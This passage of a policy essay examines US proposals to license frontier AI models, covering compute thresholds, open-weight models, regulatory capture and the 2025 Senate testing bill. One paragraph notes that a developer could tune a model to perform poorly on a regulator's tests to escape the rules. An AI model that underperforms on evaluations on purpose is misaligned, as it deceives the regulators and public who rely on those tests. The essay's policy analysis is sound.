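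The Center for AI Policy dealt with that last problem more directly by proposing a fast-track form that would quickly exempt models with clearly no catastrophic risk. Its examples were autonomous transport, demand forecasting and fraud detection. This would spare many small companies, but it would also change the proposal substantially, because the senators' own example of a high-risk use, facial recognition, is not a catastrophic risk in that sense. If Congress had adopted this version, the licence would have applied mainly to large general-purpose models, and the argument about small companies would have been much weaker.

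### Standards without a licence

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, agreed that licensing creates a barrier to entry but still wanted a regulator. He had overseen more than three million radio spectrum licences, and wrote in his Brookings commentary that they had ended up protecting their holders' business interests. Broadcasters, for instance, had gradually weakened the fairness and diversity duties that once came with a licence.

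Wheeler proposed instead to set standards for the effects of AI and apply them to everyone, whether or not they built the largest models. His example was Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gave off a weak radio signal. The FCC left the design to the manufacturer but required the toy to meet its limits on interference. He also noted that President Biden's executive order on AI had shown that government could make developers of powerful models test them for dangers without requiring a license.

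The radio comparison probably overstates the danger of AI licences. A spectrum licence has to exclude others because two stations using the same frequency in the same place would interfere with each other, but an AI regulator could license every company that qualified. The expense of meeting the rules keeps small companies out, and a standard can be as expensive to meet as a licence. Wheeler's standards would also bring compliance costs to small companies that a licence for the largest models would not cover, just as Elmo's manufacturer had to meet the FCC's criteria even though it needed no broadcasting licence.

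### Why a fixed threshold widens

Supporters who wanted to spare small companies needed a way to separate large models from the rest. The senators had named GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2.1 × 10^25 computing operations to train. By mid-2025, Epoch had listed 33 publicly disclosed models that used at least 10^25 operations, about half GPT-4's total. Of these, only GPT-4 was already on the market when the senators published their framework. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models had also reached 10^25 operations, and many of its figures are estimates based on test scores. Those estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

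Twelve developers built the 33 models. They include Google, Meta, ByteDance and the Saudi oil company Aramco, and even the younger ones, such as Mistral and Inflection, had wealthy investors. So for almost two years, a threshold at that level would have covered hardly any company most people would call small.

A fixed computing threshold would have covered more companies over time, because computing gets cheaper every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which uses Epoch AI's data, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold tenfold would delay this growth by only a few years. Maldonado, writing for the Center, cited a projection of more than 200 models above 10^26 operations by 2030. That is the middle scenario in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which projects 61 models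 if investment stalls and 528 if it booms.

The Center for AI Policy proposed letting the regulator update the threshold, but Europe's experience suggests that this may not keep it current. The AI Act uses a 2023 figure of 10^25 operations to identify models that may pose a "systemic" risk. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so.

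It is also unclear whether the threshold should go up or down. As smaller models become more capable, regulators might have to lower it to address the danger, but protecting small companies would mean raising it. Companies will also design products to stay under any threshold. According to *AI Regulation*, when the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia made slower ones that fell just under the limit.

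A test of capabilities avoids the arithmetic but has its own difficulties. A model can gain abilities after release, through further training or by being connected to other software, and a developer could try to escape the rules by adjusting a model to perform poorly on the regulator's tests. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, give the difficulty of defining the regulated product as one reason drug-style approval suits frontier AI badly, though they expect better testing methods to help.

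### Open-weight models

A licence works best when one company controls the product. If OpenAI lost its licence for GPT-4, it could switch the model off, since customers reach it through OpenAI's computers. The developer of an open-weight model couldn't do this, because people who have downloaded the parameters can run and alter their own copies even after the developer loses its licence. The developer would also struggle to report incidents because, as Brooks said of Stability AI, it cannot know exactly how the wider community will use its model. Some critics therefore told Axios that open models would be the first casualty of a licensing regime, and Thierer called Meta's LLaMA the "canary in the coal mine".

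An R Street Institute paper on open-source AI quotes a developer who warned that people working from "dorm rooms and dining tables" could never meet licensing requirements. If the threshold were GPT-4, very few of them would have needed a licence. The open-weight models on Epoch's list come from companies like Meta and Nvidia. The danger to small developers is indirect, because many of them build on models that large companies give away. If licensing led those companies to keep their parameters private, small developers would lose that free resource.

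Wheeler saw a different problem, which he called "pirate AI", after the unlicensed radio stations the FCC used to hunt down. He quoted a leaked Google document saying that the barrier to training and experimenting with models had dropped to "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop". Thierer concluded, in TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, that stopping unlicensed developers from training frontier systems would take "Orwellian" surveillance. Wheeler and Thierer were talking about different activities. A model like GPT-4 can't be trained on a laptop, and a regulator could look for such projects by tracking sales of the most advanced chips, as the Center for AI Policy suggested. Altering a model that someone else has trained is much easier to hide.

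How much a strict rule on open models would reduce competition depends partly on how much those models help smaller companies compete. Wheeler thought that many smaller businesses relied on them. David Atkinson (2025), not the Atkinson who founded ITIF, argues that open models have not really disrupted the industry's oligopolies and that their developers should meet the same legal standards as everyone else. If he is right, exempting open models would help competition less than supporters of an exemption hope. Even so, under a strict rule, the businesses that use these models would have to find a replacement and most likely pay for it.

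American licensing rules would also be hard to apply to foreign developers, as early evidence from Europe suggests. The EU requires companies that offer general-purpose models there to publish a summary of their training data. In August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported finding a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax. The researchers thought this mattered more now that models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 were reportedly comparable with the larger American ones. The senators' framework has export controls to keep advanced American models out of China, but no provision for Chinese models that Americans download.

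## Could the companies capture the licensing body, and how did supporters answer?

Regulatory capture would remain a risk even if licences were cheap and every small company could get one. The oversight body's staff might come to see the industry's problems as their own, and so accept weak tests, overlook incidents or write rules that suit the largest developers. Exempting small companies would address much of the complaint about entry barriers but would not prevent capture. It might even make capture more likely, since officials who license only a dozen developers would deal with the same few people every week.

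Castro and Omaar built the Center's case on grounds other than regulatory capture. Hawley, who co-wrote the framework, made the capture charge most bluntly. He told the May 2023 hearing that agencies "usually get controlled by the people who they're supposed to be watching" (official U.S. Senate record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). He allowed that an AI agency might be different, but said the pattern went back 100 years. Crombie, a former Microsoft AI product manager, and Nicastro, a producer at the Foundation for Economic Education, expected "all-but inevitable regulatory capture" to follow the hearings.

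The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, made a related argument. In a July 2023 memo to Congress, *Framework for Legislating on Artificial Intelligence*, EFF predicted that an AI commission with licensing power "would likely relegate the development of AI to Big Tech". Elsewhere it asked whether rules that large companies request might "cement Big Tech's own power". This is mostly the argument about shutting out competitors, which doesn't depend on capture, because an honest official applying an expensive rule would have the same effect. But the memo also gives a reason to worry about capture itself. EFF thought that having many AI researchers outside the big companies improves oversight, because policymakers have more experts to consult. If licensing reduced their number, officials would depend more on the companies for advice.

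### How it could happen

The oversight body would need people who understand the most advanced models, and many of those people work for the companies that build them. Suppose an examiner is reviewing a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, and wants to know if the test is hard enough. If only three companies have ever run such a test, the examiner will ask them. The companies may answer honestly, but their answers may still reflect what they find convenient to measure.

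Blumenthal raised this problem in May, when he told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around them". Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, thought executives were encouraging the idea that AI is too difficult for Congress to grasp. She called it "a convenient narrative" that leaves accountability to the industry. They can both be right, because the gap in knowledge is real and companies gain when officials overestimate it.

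The revolving door between the licensing body and AI companies can influence examiners through their future or past jobs. An examiner who hopes to join a leading AI company in two years has a reason not to antagonize it. One who came from such a company may still share its idea of what is reasonable, even without seeking personal gain.

Companies can also lobby over the details. The senators required developers to have testing and risk management programmes but did not specify what they should contain, so somebody would have to decide what counts as an adequate test. Large developers can send engineers and lawyers to every meeting on the subject, which a consumer group usually can't do.

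There is some evidence of capture in Europe. In a 2026 study summarised in CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*, Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón compare the EU's AI Act with its 2025 code of practice and its earlier ethics guidelines. They argue that large technology companies have a growing role in carrying out the rules that are supposed to govern them. The EU does not license general-purpose models, so avoiding licences would not by itself prevent capture. But licensing gives companies more reason to try to influence officials, because those officials can keep a product off the market.

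### The hearing of 12 September 2023

A few days after releasing the framework, Blumenthal and Hawley held a hearing on it with three witnesses: Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. The transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), contains much discussion of licensing and competition, but nobody raised capture of the proposed body by name. The term "revolving door" comes up only in Smith's denial that Microsoft's employees in China move back and forth between the company and the Chinese state.

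Smith called a licensing regime "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" but not sufficient for every problem. He compared it to a driving licence and said a company should not be able to release a model or application until it had passed "through that gate". He didn't want a single agency to handle everything. He said the Food and Drug Administration, for instance, should keep approving medicines and learn to assess the AI in them.

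Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Smith on what the licence would be for. Smith said it would be mostly for deployment, although developers might also have to tell an independent authority when a training run begins and ends. He warned against making a licence so hard to get that only a few big companies could get one, and against requiring it of people whose work doesn't call for it.

Smith's model for AI licensing was aviation, where the government certifies a new Boeing aircraft before an airline can fly it. Blumenthal agreed, and said foreign airlines had looked to the United States to approve the redesign of the 737 MAX. The example was awkward because two of those aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people, and a House committee's 2020 investigation faulted the Federal Aviation Administration for leaving too much of the certification to Boeing employees. Smith wanted AI licensing to start from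 industry standards, which would give the companies an early say in what "safe" means.

Dally was more reserved. He accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors could face "enhanced licensing and certification requirements when necessary", with lighter rules elsewhere. He wanted AI tools to be available to everyone rather than concentrated in "a few powerful firms", and he asked the senators not to put huge barriers in front of academics and entrepreneurs. He thought regulating the creation of models would be difficult because people would create them in another country. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers of all sizes, so it has a commercial reason to want many developers.

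Hartzog came closest to alleging capture. He said companies use audits, assessments and certifications to reduce the law to "managerial box-checking exercises" that protect their business models. He considered such checks necessary but wanted much more, including rules on how companies design AI systems, liability for harm, and outright bans on practices such as emotion recognition. If he is right, the licence conditions are weak even if the licensing body's staff are incorruptible, because a company can satisfy a procedural rule without changing its product.

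The senators spoke about corporate power more generally. Hawley said that Congress had "outsourced social media to the biggest corporations in the world" and must not do the same with AI. Blumenthal wanted an oversight entity with strong enforcement authority, enough resources and "the will to act". Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, doubted that Congress was ready to write a good bill. He said most senators knew little more than that AI could improve people's lives "if it doesn't make our lives worse first".

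### What company support shows

Microsoft and OpenAI both asked for licences. OpenAI's Altman had backed them in May, and his written testimony, quoted in Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI ‘Licenses’*, also proposed incentives for companies to comply. Microsoft soon published a blueprint in which a new agency would license "highly capable" foundation models, Axios (2023) reported. OpenAI's co-founders wanted to exempt companies and open-source projects below the threshold from licences and audits, according to Quartz (2023).

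These companies stood to gain from licensing. They already tested their models, so a licensing requirement would have added relatively little to their burden while obliging competitors to test theirs too. It would also have given them an official answer to public distrust. When Hawley asked why parents should trust Microsoft with a chatbot open to 13-year-olds, Smith said he wasn't asking for trust. "That's why you have a licensing obligation," he said, and Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed yet.

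But people who were sincerely worried would have asked for much the same thing. Marcus, a critic of OpenAI's technology, told the May hearing that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent". Altman said the regulatory pressure should be on his own company, Google and the few others in the lead, a position that would suit either a responsible executive or a clever lobbyist. The large companies also disagreed with one another. IBM and Google argued against a new AI agency, which they would have had little reason to do if licensing simply favoured incumbents.

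How companies respond to a specific bill is better evidence of their views than their testimony. The AI Now Institute points to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required documentation and reviews from the largest developers of a narrow class of advanced models. Large parts of the industry opposed it, including OpenAI, which argued that such rules should be federal. Support for regulation in general therefore didn't extend to every bill, although a company can sincerely want a federal licence and oppose a state law.

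Motives also matter less to capture than people tend to assume, because officials may find it easier to resist a cynical lobbyist than a helpful engineer whom they like and believe. According to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, Blumenthal told reporters after the May hearing that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs". At the end of the September hearing he said he could "go down our framework and tie the proposals to specific comments" from Altman and other witnesses. Those witnesses included critics of the industry, and hearings are meant for listening to testimony, but his remarks suggest that the companies' influence would have begun with the drafting of the law, before the oversight body had hired anyone.

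### Keeping the staff independent

The senators explicitly aimed only one measure at capture, the framework's conflict-of-interest rules for staff. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office gives no details of these rules, so Congress would still have had to decide how long a former examiner must wait before joining a licensed company, whether staff could own shares in one, and whether a recruit could examine a former employer.

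Strict answers to those questions could deter experts from joining the licensing body. A researcher barred from the industry for two years after leaving government might turn down the job, and the body would then rely even more on company experts. The rules also do little about lobbying, since a company can shape a standard without hiring an official.

Blumenthal proposed to solve the expertise problem with money and scientists, but the framework includes no budget. The Center for AI Policy wanted government experts to search actively for risks and track advanced AI chips. It also proposed that developers supply the analyses of whether their own models can write malware or design biological weapons. Relying on developers may be unavoidable because they know their models best, but the licensing body would need enough skilled staff to repeat the important tests. The Center for AI Policy did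 not discuss capture, so its proposals are only an implicit answer to the charge.

### Enforcement that doesn't depend on the body

Hawley had proposed private lawsuits in May as a direct answer to the capture problem. The framework would let injured people sue AI companies regardless of the oversight body's view, so companies could still be held liable in court even if they had captured that body.

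Marcus objected that lawsuits would make many lawyers rich but could take a decade or more, and that existing law has gaps, for instance on mass-produced misinformation. Hawley replied that the threat of litigation is powerful in itself. He is probably right about harms that a victim can recognise and prove. But if an AI system contributes a little to thousands of separate frauds, perhaps no victim would have a case worth bringing. The licence could also hinder lawsuits, because a company would surely tell the court that it had met every federal condition. The senators did not say how much that should count.

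The Center for AI Policy proposed strict liability for AI developers whose models cause more than $100 million in tangible damage. This would help here, though the center gave other reasons for it. Victims would not have to prove negligence, so courts would have less need to rely on industry standards that might be weak or out of date.

Enforcement by state attorneys general could provide a similar check, but this is an inference from the framework's design. When Blumenthal spoke of his and Hawley's "deep and abiding affection" for the powers of their former office, he was arguing for effective enforcement and did not mention capture. Companies would find it difficult to win over fifty separate offices, and an ambitious attorney general may gain politically from suing a company. Still, the senators proposed only to consider giving states this power, and a state office might depend on the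 federal body for technical evidence.

A later Senate draft shows how a bargain in Congress could weaken that check. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a plan in September 2026 that combined a federal duty of care and a power to block releases with a provision to override state AI laws. States might still enforce the federal rules if Congress let them, but they would have less freedom to act if federal officials went easy on the companies.

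### Letting outsiders watch

The framework's public database and its data access for independent researchers could also help expose a captured regulator. The senators presented both as ways to promote responsibility and help consumers, so it is again an inference that they would help against capture. A journalist could see, for example, that a model had kept its licence despite causing a string of serious incidents, and could ask why.

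That works only if the database is complete, and much of it would come from the companies' own incident reports. The senators did not require the body to publish its audits or its reasons for granting a licence, which someone investigating capture would most want to see. Hartzog told the September hearing that transparency doesn't produce accountability on its own. The right to sue matters here too, because somebody has to be able to act on what the public learns.

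Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute wrote in their letter that "Industry voices should not dominate the conversation" and wanted civil society, academics and the public at the centre of policymaking. The remark was about writing policy, not running an agency, and the letter does not use the word "capture". They also demanded that developers prove an advanced system safe. That would stop officials from approving a system by doing nothing, but captured officials could still accept poor evidence. The two groups named the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration as a model for the new body, although American carmakers certify their own vehicles.

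### Would no regulator be better?

Supporters could also say that companies are in charge when there is no regulator. Hawley's remark about social media implies this, and in July 2023 he spoke of "massive companies that threaten to become a total law unto themselves", according to his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. At a later hearing, Blumenthal said that companies were cutting corners on safety and that "the incentives for a race to the bottom are overwhelming", according to Tech Policy Press's transcript. Both men were making the general case for legislation, not responding to the objection about capture.

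The supporters' answer is fair against anyone who treats the risk of capture as a sufficient reason to do nothing, since a regulator that the industry influences half the time may still prevent some harm. But a captured regulator can be worse than none. Marcus warned in May of a regime that keeps out small companies while "nothing really happens", and a government licence could persuade people that an unsafe product is safe. The answer is also weaker against the Center, which never proposed leaving AI entirely unregulated. It preferred to rely on existing agencies, although those can be captured too.

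### From a licence to compulsory testing

On 29 September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a much more detailed proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone who deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

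This resembles a licence but leaves out the central feature, a requirement that the system pass. The ban on deployment applies to developers who don't participate or don't provide information, so a developer could apparently take part, receive a report describing serious dangers, and release the model anyway. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a ban that lasts until the system meets safety criteria, and Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* refers to "testing and approval", but the bill's wording is weaker. Officials might still be able to delay a release, since the bill doesn't define when a developer has finished participating.

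The bill also settles some questions from 2023. It would cover a company once the company starts training a large enough system, but its ban applies only to release, including release of an open-weight model. That is close to what Smith had suggested to Ossoff. High-risk uses such as facial recognition are no longer a separate trigger. Licensing becomes a possible later step. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan recommending, among other things, "licensing requirements". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

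The bill omits most of the 2023 framework's safeguards against capture. It has no special conflict-of-interest rules, public database, role for state attorneys general or private right to sue. Much of the testing would be classified, which makes sense for biological weapons but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the testers are too lenient. The bill does call for independent outside assessments where feasible, and the department could not change the computing threshold without a vote of Congress, so companies could not get it raised quietly. Hawley put the right to sue into a separate bill that week with Senator Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and make developers liable for failing to take reasonable care.

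Hawley and Blumenthal said they were acting because AI's risks were growing "unchecked and underreported", according to a press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). Critics mostly argued that the bill would harm innovation. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted in Reason, called it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". That overstates the bill, which sets no pass mark, though it may be a fair prediction of what the programme could become. Reason itself objected that companies would spend time and money on compliance instead of on staying ahead of other countries. The White House was giving similar warnings about innovation and China at the time, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025).

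The bill had not become law by late 2026. LegisLetter's tracking page *S. 2938* lists no action after the bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Ted Cruz, who had attacked licensing in 2023, chaired that committee. Its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, published her own principles, which included a federal role in testing, on 7 October 2026, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

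The Center for American Progress said the Trump administration was running a de facto licensing system in "near-total secrecy". If that is accurate, outsiders have no good way to tell whether officials are steering the companies or the other way round.

The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in September 2026 include the use of outside auditors. An outside auditor may notice things that a company's own staff miss or prefer not to mention. But an auditor hired by the developer has a reason to please it. The House draft of June 2026 would have required auditors to get a federal licence, which officials could presumably have revoked if an auditor was too lenient. The voluntary commitments give officials no such legal power.
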